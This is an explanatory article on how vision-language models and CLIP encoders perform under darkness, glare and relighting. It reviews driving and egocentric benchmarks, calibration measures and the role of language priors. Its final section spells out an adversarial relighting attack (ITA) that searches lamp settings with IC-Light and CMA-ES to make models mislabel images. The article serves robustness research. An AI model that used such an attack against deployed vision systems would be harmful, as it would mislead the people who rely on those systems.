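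There are no separate categories for small objects or colour. The only evidence about small objects comes from the milk price and similar examples. In one example involving colour, a model mentioned a building's white trim and contrasting façade by day but only its windows and their frames at night. DarkQA provides stronger evidence on colour, since one model there called most objects black at the darkest level.

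Some of the lost accuracy comes from refusals. The judge was told to mark "impossible to answer" as incorrect, and three of the eight published night failures are replies of this kind, even though the prompt told the models to answer anyway. Refusals and invented answers count equally as errors, although someone asking the price of milk would be much better off with a refusal than with an invented price.

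### What matching leaves open

Matched videos keep the place, route, fixed objects and question the same, which rules out most other explanations for a day-night gap. But the camera still works differently in the dark and may produce blurred or grainy images. Zhang and colleagues mention blur from head movements, colour shifts and fluctuating automatic exposure in night video.

The 25% decline on the Sofia videos therefore measures the combined effect of changes in the scene and the camera at night. That is the relevant number for someone wearing camera glasses, but an engineer can't tell from it whether a brighter lens, a steadier mount or a different model would help most.

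Rendering could separate these causes, and the rendered videos come in three levels of difficulty. The easy level is moderately dark. The medium level has a narrower beam of light or none, and coarser rendering makes the picture grainier. The hard level adds motion blur. Average accuracy was 18.5% on the easy level, 15.9% on the medium level and 13.0% on the hard level.

The last drop of 2.9 points may not be due to blur, even though blur is the only setting that changed. Zhang and colleagues describe the scenes and questions as fixed while the settings vary, but the percentages in their results fit 1,430 easy, 387 medium and 212 hard questions, which add up to exactly the 2,029 in the rendered set. So the levels appear to contain different questions, and the hard ones might have been harder in good light too. Rendering the same walks at all three levels would show whether blur caused the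 drop.

### Why unmatched comparisons mislead

EgoNight also includes 20 night clips from Oxford that have no matching daytime video. Zhang and colleagues consider the lighting in these clips more difficult than in the other videos, but GPT-4.1 scored higher on them (39%) than on the Sofia clips (31%) or the rendered ones (28%). The researchers attribute this to easier questions, because people struggle to write hard questions about a dark scene when they can't see its details and have no day video to consult.

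The same problem affects larger comparisons. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, tested whether models can guide different users past an obstacle. The users are a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot, a drone, a person with impaired vision and a person in a wheelchair. The model writes instructions for the humanoid and the two people, and predicts movements for the other two. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the average success rates on the two kinds of task:

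$$\mathrm{AccSR} = \frac{2\,S_{\mathrm{lang}}\,S_{\mathrm{act}}}{S_{\mathrm{lang}} + S_{\mathrm{act}}}$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{lang}}$ is the success rate for instructions and $S_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the success rate for movements. A model must do reasonably well at both to get a good score. Hu and colleagues labelled each scene by its lighting, using "low vision" for poor visibility, and reported the score for each label.

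| Model | Day | Night | Low vision | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.260 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.195 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.127 |

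Four of the seven models did better at night than by day, and the averages over all seven are almost identical (0.291 and 0.292). All seven did worse at dusk than by day. Hu and colleagues conclude that lighting remains an important source of difficulty. But dusk is normally brighter than night, so if a lack of light caused the failures, the dusk scores should lie between the day and night scores.

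A likelier explanation is that the groups contain different scenes. Streets at night have less traffic and fewer pedestrians, and people tend to film where there are lamps. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of easy routes and 20% of hard ones by day, and on 45% and 15% at night. If half the day routes are easy but 80% of the night routes are, it scores 35% by day and 39% at night, although darkness made it worse on both kinds of route. In general, the difference between two groups has two parts:

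$$A^N - A^D = \sum_k w^N_k\,(A^N_k - A^D_k) + \sum_k (w^N_k - w^D_k)\,A^D_k$$

$N$ and $D$ stand for night and day, $A_k$ is the success rate on routes of type $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of routes of that type. The first sum is the effect of night on comparable routes, which is −5 points in the invented example. The second is the effect of the different mix of routes, which is +9 points. Matching makes the shares equal, so the second sum is zero. Splitting scenes by a lighting label gives only the two effects combined.

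Path shape alone can make a difference of this size. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.412 on wide paths and 0.358 on constrained ones, a bigger gap than between its day and night scores. The night and dusk groups are also small. If the 100 test scenes follow the lighting proportions of the full dataset, about 25 show night and 13 show dusk. Each scene has around 19 routes, but these share surroundings, so a few unusually difficult places could lower the dusk score for every model. Hu and colleagues ran each model once and report no margins of error.

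The task may also be fairly insensitive to light. Along with the pictures, the prompt gives the model the relative positions of the goal and the obstacle, so it can plan part of the route from the text alone. In a separate analysis, Qwen3-VL-8B misnamed the obstacle and still produced a successful movement on 33% of the routes. The obstacles are virtual objects that look less realistic than the scenes around them, so a virtual traffic cone in a dark street may be easier to spot than a real one.

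For these reasons, VLAN is poor evidence that models cope well at night or that dusk is especially hard for them. Its scenes are 3D reconstructions, and Hu and colleagues note that the same geometry can appear under several lighting conditions. Comparing scores only within those places, with the same routes and obstacles, could make VLAN a good test of both claims, because the mix of scenes would no longer affect the results.

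## Why answers can stay plausible when the image is degraded

VLMs seldom produce nonsense when the lighting is bad. They usually name an ordinary object or predict an ordinary event, and quite often the answer is right. According to the common explanation, the change in light alters the encoder's output, so the language model gets less information or wrong information. It then fills the gap with its language prior, the answer it would favour from the question's wording alone. Both of these happen, but it is harder to say how much of the plausibility comes from the prior, because many tests give a good guess the same score as a correct reading of the image.

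### How far lighting moves an embedding

Small brightness changes barely move CLIP's embeddings. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) compared the embeddings of 13,312 web images before and after nine kinds of edit. Changing brightness and contrast by up to 20% was one of the least disruptive edits, with about as little effect as mirroring the picture. Colour jitter, which also alters hue and saturation, moved the embeddings more. Random noise moved them most, but it left little visible detail, so the ranking partly reflects how strong each edit was.

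A small average shift in the embeddings can still reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) embedded several edited versions of each picture and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which is 0 if the edits don't change the embedding. Under brightness changes, the zero-shot accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 68.4% to 66.3% on ImageNet and from 92.0% to 88.4% on Food101, a set of food photographs. Across all the edits they tried, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. One would expect this if most pictures have a wide margin between the best label and the runner-up, and only those with a narrow margin change label.

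The losses vary by kind of object. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) used embeddings to look up pictures of the same category, and found that brightness and gamma changes caused many errors in some categories and few in others. It attributes the difference to some categories depending more on colour and texture.

Colour shifts seem to do more harm than contrast shifts. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports that correcting images before CLIP processes them raised accuracy by 9.9% for colour shifts and 4.1% for contrast shifts, so the shifts presumably lowered CLIP's accuracy by at least that much.

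Real changes in lighting can alter an image's embedding more than a change of object does. *Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) used photographs of pairs of similar objects, with each object under four lightings. For a given photograph, a CLIP-based score was used to find the most similar of the other seven, three of which showed the same object. The match was correct somewhat more than 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. In the remaining cases, the nearest photograph showed the other object, so the new lighting had changed the embedding more than swapping the object would have. But this is a hard test, because telling two similar objects apart requires much finer detail than telling an apple from a dog.

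Other encoders may be less sensitive to lighting changes. In a few example pictures from *PI-Light* (2026), a paper on relighting software, the cosine similarity between features from the encoder DINOv2 stayed above 0.97 when only the lighting changed, but fell to about 0.90 when the scene itself degraded. The features came from a layer chosen because it worked well for the paper's purpose, so other layers may be more sensitive to light.

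### Colour and material under changed light

People see a white wall as white even under an orange lamp. Psychologists call this colour constancy, and a VLM needs something like it to answer questions about objects rather than pixels. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 VLMs on adapted psychology experiments. The models averaged 58.8% on colour constancy and 72.3% on shape constancy (recognizing a shape from a different angle). Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 10 points higher on colour, on average, but size explained only about a tenth of the variation between models. The averages are hard to interpret without human or chance scores for comparison, and they include many small, weak models. The strongest models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90% on the tests.

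A newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, does well on a related task, matching materials under different lighting. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests whether a model can pick which of two objects has the same material as a reference object. The objects vary in shape and material and were rendered in six surroundings with different lighting. When the lighting differed between the reference and the candidates, Qwen3.8-27B picked correctly 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. The model had more trouble when the shape differed instead, picking correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 83.1% for people.

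The older LLaVA-1.6 scored 49.9%, no better than a coin toss, in both its 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that better image encoders may explain part of the progress, since LLaVA-1.6 uses CLIP and the more recent Qwen3-VL uses an encoder based on SigLIP 2. That is plausible, but the two also differ in their language models and training data.

When the encoder gets a colour wrong, the language model may base its answer on the error. *ColorBench* (2025), a test of colour understanding, includes an example in which a model reasoned step by step from mistaken colour categories to a wrong answer.

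### What the language model adds

Bayes' rule describes how a sensible guesser would combine a prior with visual evidence. Suppose the question is whether a car is turning left or going ahead, and let $v$ be the encoder's output and $q$ the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{left}\mid v,q)}{P(\text{ahead}\mid v,q)} = \frac{P(\text{left}\mid q)}{P(\text{ahead}\mid q)} \times \frac{P(v\mid \text{left},q)}{P(v\mid \text{ahead},q)}$$

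The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the strength of the evidence. Say that 80% of cars go ahead and 20% turn left, so the prior odds of a left turn are 1 to 4. In a clear picture the indicator light is visible, and the encoder's output is 20 times likelier for a turning car than for one going ahead. The odds become 5 to 1, and "left" has a probability of 83%. Glare then hides the indicator, and the remaining evidence favours a turn by only 2 to 1. The odds are now 1 to 2, and the best answer is "going ahead", with a probability of 67%. (All these numbers are invented.)

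Under this rule, answers can stay plausible as evidence weakens because the fallback is, by definition, the most common answer. A sensible guesser would also become less sure. A VLM may not calculate anything like this.

Lighting can also give a model misleading evidence, causing errors that a fallback to priors doesn't explain. In extreme darkness, for example, some models in DarkQA did worse than a language model given no image, most clearly on colour questions, so the dark images had probably misled them.

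Plenty of evidence shows that VLMs will answer questions about images they haven't received. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions about pictures that were never supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. This shows that models will invent details, but invented answers keep accuracy up only when they are correct.

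How often models answer correctly without the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 46% of 4,751 visual questions, at least one of five models answered correctly with no image. Five independent guessers who were each right only 12% of the time would together do equally well. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40 to 69% of a set of basic questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. On questions like those, priors could not make up for much damage to the image.

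### DriveBench

The best-known case for language priors comes from driving. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench from 200 moments in DriveLM, an existing set of questions about street scenes filmed by a car's six cameras. Its 1,261 questions cover perception (what is in the scene and how a given object is moving), prediction (what objects will do next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (the car's own steering and speed).

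The researchers degraded the pictures in 15 ways. Two change brightness directly. "Brightness" scales the pixel values up, and "Dark" scales them down along a gamma curve and adds simulated photon and sensor noise. The others include fog, snow, rain, water on the lens, colour saturation, blur, dead cameras and video compression. The researchers also tested a condition they call "text-only", in which every picture is completely black.

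Most of the 12 VLMs scored about as well on degraded pictures as on clean ones. Xie and colleagues also report the percentage of multiple-choice questions that seven of the models answered correctly with clean and black pictures. Guessing would score about 33% on the perception questions and 25% on the behaviour questions.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
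|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

Without the image, four of the seven models scored almost as well on perception. The other three lost between 20 and 37 points, so the main finding doesn't hold for every model. The behaviour results are weak evidence about robustness because most models, including GPT-4o at 25.5%, were already close to guessing with clean images and couldn't fall much further.

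People lost much more. With clean pictures, they answered 93.3% of the perception questions and 69.5% of the behaviour questions correctly. Xie and colleagues report the degraded-picture results mainly as marks out of 100, which fell from 47.7 to 38.3 on perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behaviour. A correct perception answer with no explanation earned 50 marks, and people gave no explanations, so the perception drop implies a loss of nearly 20 percentage points in accuracy. This confirms that the edits removed information people had been using. But the human test covered only 15 of the 200 moments, and the average includes pictures from dead cameras, so these results don't show how much people lose to lighting alone.

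### How "going ahead" earns marks

In the original DriveLM data, 78.6% of the behaviour answers are "going straight", so a model that always gave this answer would outscore most models that use the image. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers, but "going ahead" is still correct for about half of the perception questions. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer for every image and scored exactly 50% in every condition.

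The best model scored 60% on clean images, only ten points above the 50% it would have got by always answering "going ahead". A model that falls back on that answer when the image is dark can therefore lose at most ten points, however little it can detect in the image.

GPT-4o scored 59.5% with black pictures, which is higher than it would score by always giving the same answer. The questions name the camera and give the object's position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues show that models can use these clues to guess how something is moving. The choice of questions may also have helped, since the researchers favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer correctly. They did this to exclude questions with too few visual cues, but it also meant they could include questions whose answers GPT-4o would have guessed.

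Longer answers could get high marks for invented details because the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, received text but no pictures. On a multiple-choice perception question, it gave 50 marks for the right choice and up to 50 more for describing the object, its position and the conditions. In one example, Qwen2-VL-72B received 75 marks for identifying a car that was going ahead. Given a black picture, it answered that the object was in the centre of the image with no sign of turning, and again received 75. On a prediction question about which objects the car should notice first, an invented answer listing two parked cars and a building received 81 marks, while the answer based on the real picture received 58.

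The models may have detected the damage even when their answers didn't reflect it. When the question mentioned that the picture was dark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 21. Answers became more uncertain, and some said that the object's motion couldn't be determined. LLaVA-1.5-7B could name the type of weather or lighting damage about 70% of the time, so information about the bad lighting did get through the encoder. But its driving answers hardly changed, which shows that the model didn't use that information when answering.

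### Glare on four sets of driving questions

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested newer models on a wider range of questions and measured the models' confidence. They used three general VLMs and two built for driving, all with 10 billion parameters or fewer, and degraded the images with glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens.

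For glare, the software adds a bright spot at a random place $(c_x, c_y)$:

$$I'(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(I(x,y) + 255\,\alpha\, e^{-\frac{(x-c_x)^2+(y-c_y)^2}{2r^2}},\; 0,\; 255\right)$$

Here $I$ is the original pixel value and $I'$ the new one. The strength $\alpha$ varies between 1 and 1.5, and the radius $r$ between 150 and 300 pixels. Since $\alpha$ is at least 1, clipping always turns the centre pure white. With $\alpha = 1.25$ and $r = 225$, a mid-grey of 128 turns white up to about 305 pixels from the centre. In a 1600 by 900 pixel picture, that disc would cover about a fifth of the area, and everything mid-grey or lighter in it would disappear.

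The glare here is centered on a random point, which may land on an important car or on empty sky, while real glare comes from a lamp or the sun. With real glare, a camera on automatic exposure would probably also darken the rest of the picture.

The table lists the clean score, then the score under glare, for two of the question sets. ECE and AUROC measure confidence.

| Model | DrivingVQA accuracy | NuScenes-QA-mini accuracy | NuScenes-QA-mini ECE | NuScenes-QA-mini AUROC |
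|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 → 56.4 | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 → 54.7 | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 → 52.8 | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 → 50.9 | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

DrivingVQA consists of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. Glare changed no model's accuracy on it by more than a point. The questions in NuScenes-QA-mini are about whether objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing, and the models answer in their own words. Glare lowered the three general models' scores on these questions by between 7 and 13 points, more than any of the other three kinds of damage.

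The likely reason is that knowledge of traffic rules helps with a theory test but not with counting the cars in a particular street. Image size could also matter, because the glare has a fixed size in pixels and so covers a smaller share of a larger picture. A theory question may also depend on one big road sign that the glare usually misses. Running the models without images would have separated these explanations, but Mammen and colleagues didn't do this.

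The other two sets are less informative. On STRIDE-QA, which asks for distances and directions, no model got more than 18.1% right even with clean pictures. The last set has only 50 questions, so when Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 42% to 50% under glare, it had answered just four more questions correctly.

### Confidence when accuracy falls

A driver-assistance system could tolerate more errors if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely the two match. The tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

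$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. Confidence is 30 points higher than accuracy in the first group and equal to it in the second, so the ECE is 15 points.

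If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence on NuScenes-QA-mini was about 92% with clean images (accuracy of 42.1 plus ECE of 49.5) and 93% under glare (29.5 plus 63.4), even though it got far more answers wrong under glare. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, rose from 47.5 to 60.0, close to what a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of about 92%. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an unchanged average confidence of 93% for Gemma4-E4B and a rise from 74% to 78% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

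The sensible guesser in the Bayes example would have become less confident. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA with no image. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48.6% and ECE rose from 30.5 to 37.7 points, so confidence again stayed about the same.

AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all has an AUROC of 50%.

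A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. For example, a model that is right half the time and always 50% confident has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. DriveFusionQA-4B comes closest to this on DrivingVQA. With clean pictures, it had the lowest ECE of the five models (13.5) and an AUROC of 49%.

Mammen and colleagues calculated AUROC using a score that considers how much the important parts of the image contributed to the answer, as well as the model's confidence. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered AUROC for four of the five models. One of the four, DriveFusionQA-4B, gained a point in accuracy while its AUROC fell by nearly seven, so accuracy alone would not have shown that glare harmed it.

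### Which results need language priors

Stable accuracy can mean that the model can still extract the relevant details from the degraded image, that it can answer without the image, or that new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. Qwen3.5-9B got about six more DrivingVQA questions out of 1,000 right under glare. That could mean that six wrong answers became right, or that 106 became right while 100 became wrong.

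A control with no image separates the first two possibilities. The share of the picture's contribution that survives the damage is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{degraded}} - A_{\text{blind}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{blind}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. $R$ is 1 if the damage does no harm and 0 if the damaged picture is no better than none. For GPT-4o on the DriveBench perception questions the denominator is about zero, because the model did equally well with black pictures. Its steady score under darkness or fog is therefore no evidence of robustness. Priors and clues in the wording are enough to explain it, and something of the sort is necessary to explain the 59.5% with black pictures.

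Other results can only be explained by visual evidence. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA answered 94% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. With no image, it always answered "no" and scored 50%. With about half of each picture blacked out, it still scored 88% ($R$ = 0.86), and with three-quarters blacked out it scored 78% ($R$ = 0.64). A prior of "no" could not produce those scores. The prior does show in the errors, because as more of the picture was blacked out, the model missed more things that were there (8% with the full picture, then 22% and 39%) but seldom reported things that were not.

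Some DriveBench results are also consistent with models still using damaged images. On the prediction questions, Qwen2-VL-72B scored an average of 49.4 with clean pictures, 43.5 with damaged ones and 5.6 with black ones. The damaged pictures appear to have kept most of their value, but the very low score with black pictures suggests that the model often declined to answer them. Refusals score low even if the model could have guessed well, which inflates $R$. Xie and colleagues also describe GPT-4o correctly identifying a bus and a pedestrian in a darkened scene, although the position clues in a question would not reveal what the objects were.

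The glare results are in between. The drop on NuScenes-QA-mini shows that the general models had been using the image. Mammen and colleagues argue that the models still got some information from the degraded image, since the AUROC stayed above chance. That argument is reasonable for Qwen3.5-9B, with an AUROC of 60%, but much weaker for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, at 52%. Without a blind score, nobody can tell whether the 29.5% that Qwen3.5-9B retained came from the visible parts of the street or from what it had learned about how many cars a street usually has.

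*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone doesn't reveal whether a model used the picture, and therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives when the picture is missing. A match is still ambiguous, because a model that sees a car going straight ahead gives the same answer as one that assumes it. Uncommon scenes, such as a turning car or a street with no cars, are informative because the picture contradicts what the model would assume without it.

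## Searching for relit images that make models fail

A worst-case search looks for the lighting that most misleads the model on each picture, whereas Mammen and colleagues placed glare at random in street scenes.

To search this way with ordinary photographs, testers need software that can relight them. Two research groups did this in 2025 using the same relighting model, IC-Light. Both made VLMs fail far more often, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from lighting that could exist in a real scene.

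### How IC-Light relights a picture

IC-Light is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict the random noise that has been added to a picture. It can then produce a new picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. In *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025) also gave the network a picture of the same subject under different lighting and a small map of the light they wanted. The network learned to redraw the subject under that light.

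Few photographs come in pairs that differ only in lighting, so the team made most of the pairs. For about 6 million existing images, software estimated the surface colours and added artificial shading, shadows and highlights to create a second version. The altered version served as the input and the original as the target. The team also rendered 4 million examples from 3D models and used a much smaller set from light stages, rigs that photograph a subject under one lamp at a time.

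IC-Light's training data includes 6 million images selected from a pool of 50 million because CLIP matched them to words such as "beautiful lighting". The model therefore probably learned more from attractive or dramatic light than from the dim light of corridors and car parks.

A network trained this way could easily change the subject along with the light. To discourage that, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that light adds up:

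$$I_{L_1+L_2} = T(L_1 + L_2) = I_{L_1} + I_{L_2}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are two lightings, and $I$ is the light that reaches the camera. The scene's shapes and materials determine $T$, a table of how much light each source sends to each pixel. If a wall reflects 20% as much light as white under the left lamp alone and 30% under the right lamp alone, it reflects 50% with both lamps on.

During training, the team split the lighting into two random parts, had the network make a prediction for each, and penalized it when the combined predictions didn't match the fully lit picture. A network that turns a red jumper brown under one of the parts usually fails this check. Stored pixel values don't add up as light does (in the example, values of about 123 and 148 combine to about 186), so a small extra network learns how to combine the predictions. The penalty applies only to the picture's main subject,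 so it doesn't stop the network from altering the background.

The team tested IC-Light on 50,000 renderings from outside its training data. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 23.7 decibels, a typical error of about 17 on the 0 to 255 scale. Without the penalty, the ratio was 20.3 decibels, an error of about 25. Some of this error is harmless, such as a shadow that is slightly too soft, but the score doesn't distinguish a misplaced shadow from a changed object. When the team continued training without the altered photographs, the model made mistakes such as turning a yellow hat black. The team also acknowledges that diffusion models tend to change a picture's content at random.

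### Three lamps and a score

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu and colleagues call their method the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). It describes a lamp with four numbers, which are its horizontal and vertical position in the picture ($x_i$ and $y_i$), its intensity $I_i$ and its radius $r_i$. The brightness at a point $z$ is the sum over three lamps:

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

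Each lamp is a soft round spot of light, brightest in the middle. ITA limits its radius to between 10 and 50 pixels. With a radius of 50 pixels, the brightness falls to 61% of its peak at 50 pixels from the center and 14% at 100. With a radius of 10 pixels, it falls to 14% at 20 pixels. IC-Light redraws the photograph to match this pattern of light.

The formula has no term for general room light. In a 640-by-480-pixel picture, a common size in COCO, three lamps with the largest radius would leave roughly two-thirds of the pattern below 14% of a lamp's peak. IC-Light doesn't simply multiply the photograph by the pattern, so the relit picture may be brighter than this suggests. Still, ITA seems to explore mainly dark scenes with a few bright spots, which are a small part of what could count as unfamiliar lighting.

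The lamps also have no depth. In a real room, a lamp's effect on a surface depends on its distance from the surface and the angle of its light. IC-Light has to estimate both from the flat pattern and the photograph.

ITA gives every relit picture a score with three parts. The first is high when CLIP assigns a low probability to the correct label:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log\frac{e^{V_t}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

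$V_j$ is the cosine similarity between the relit picture and label $j$, one of the 80 COCO object names, and $t$ is the correct label. The second part, $L_{\text{perc}}$, uses features from another network to measure how different the relit picture looks from the original. The third, $L_{\text{dis}}$, is a penalty for lamps less than 50 units apart, which is meant to stop all three from merging into one. The total is

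$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{perc}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{dis}}$$

Two lamps that are 20 pixels apart and otherwise identical add 30 to $L_{\text{dis}}$, and so 0.3 to the total.

The printed formula can't be exactly what Liu and colleagues used. They say in the published supplement that the search maximizes this total, which would reward pictures that look less like the original and lamps that sit close together. They intend the opposite, so their software presumably subtracts the second and third parts.

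The formula for $L_{\text{adv}}$ also omits the scale of 100 that CLIP normally applies to similarities. Without it, a drop of 0.08 in similarity to the correct label changes $L_{\text{adv}}$ by only about 0.08, which a modest penalty for visual change could outweigh. Applying the scale could turn the same drop into a change of several units, and the penalty would hardly matter. The paper therefore leaves unclear how strongly ITA protects a picture's appearance.

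### The search

Many attacks on image models use gradients, which show how a tiny change to each input would affect the score. Liu and colleagues treat IC-Light as unsuitable for this because it removes noise in many steps. They instead use CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs only the scores.

The search keeps a bell-shaped distribution over twelve numbers, four for each lamp. In each round it draws 20 sets of numbers, brings them within the permitted ranges, relights the photograph with each set and scores the results. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the sets that scored best and widens it in the directions that helped. If bright lamps near the left edge scored well, the next round will contain more of them. The search stops after 200 rounds, or sooner if the best score stops improving.

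Liu and colleagues report that the search took about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, or 0.6 seconds per lighting if all 200 rounds ran. An attacker would also need the CLIP model's similarity scores, which are easy to get for the public models in these tests.

### Random and searched losses

The test pictures were 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories, each clearly showing the labelled object. Liu and colleagues posted the results in March 2025 and presented the paper at the computer vision conference ICCV later that year. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent and divides the total loss into the loss from random lamps and the further loss from the search.

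| Encoder | Original | Random lamps | Searched lamps | Lost to random lamps | Further loss from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 | 26 | 25 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 | 17 | 17 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 | 5 | 9 |

For three of the four encoders, random lamps caused at least half of the total loss in accuracy. The paper reports a 54% attack success rate for OpenCLIP, which includes the 3% of pictures the model already got wrong and the 26 points it lost without any search.

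Some pictures must be much more likely to fail than others. If every picture had the same 29% chance of failing under a random lighting, all but about one in a thousand would fail at least once in a single round of 20 lightings. Yet 46% of the pictures kept their correct label after a search of up to 4,000 lightings. As with milder brightness changes, the average loss probably comes mostly from pictures whose correct label had only a narrow lead over other labels.

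The search probably didn't find the worst lighting. The main results use three lamps, but in a separate comparison, attacks with two lamps succeeded more often. A search with more rounds or other lamp settings might lower the scores below 46%.

Liu and colleagues also ran two older attacks, which change only part of a picture by adding a shadow or a patch of light. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 84% with the shadow and 94% with the patch. Random relighting lowered its accuracy more than either attack did. Relighting the whole scene may be a more severe change, or IC-Light may lower accuracy in ways unrelated to the lighting.

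Many of the resulting mistakes are easy to understand. In examples from Liu and colleagues, OpenCLIP labeled a bird as a kite, a mobile phone as a remote control and a pizza as an oven. In others under unfamiliar lighting, it labeled a microwave as a refrigerator with 27.6% probability, a dog as a cat with 60.7%, and a bus as a truck with 85.0%. A system that rejected labels below 50% would have rejected the refrigerator label but accepted the other two.

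Some errors may be less serious than they look, because many COCO photographs show several kinds of object and this test accepts only one label. If the lamps leave a pizza in the dark and light up an oven behind it, the answer "oven" counts as wrong even though the photograph shows an oven. Accepting the name of any object in the photograph would show how often this happened.

### Showing the images to other models

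Lighting that misleads one model may also mislead another, which researchers call transfer. ITA relies on this to attack VLMs that write text. The researchers searched for damaging lighting using the kind of encoder a VLM contains, then showed the relit pictures to the whole VLM. Four of their VLMs use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other two EVA-CLIP. GPT-4 judged the answers and captions, and the scores are percentages.

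| VLM | Encoder | VQA: original → random → searched | Captions: original → random → searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | CLIP | 68 → 59 → 48 | 78.6 → 69.0 → 63.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | CLIP | 64 → 50 → 43 | 72.1 → 69.2 → 61.6 |
| OpenFlamingo, 3B | CLIP | 45 → 40 → 19 | 70.2 → 66.4 → 53.9 |
| BLIP-2, 3.4B | CLIP | 63 → 48 → 38 | 75.1 → 67.4 → 60.9 |
| BLIP-2, 4.1B | EVA-CLIP | 54 → 51 → 33 | 75.0 → 69.5 → 62.0 |
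| InstructBLIP, 4.1B | EVA-CLIP | 68 → 57 → 44 | 76.5 → 69.0 → 63.2 |

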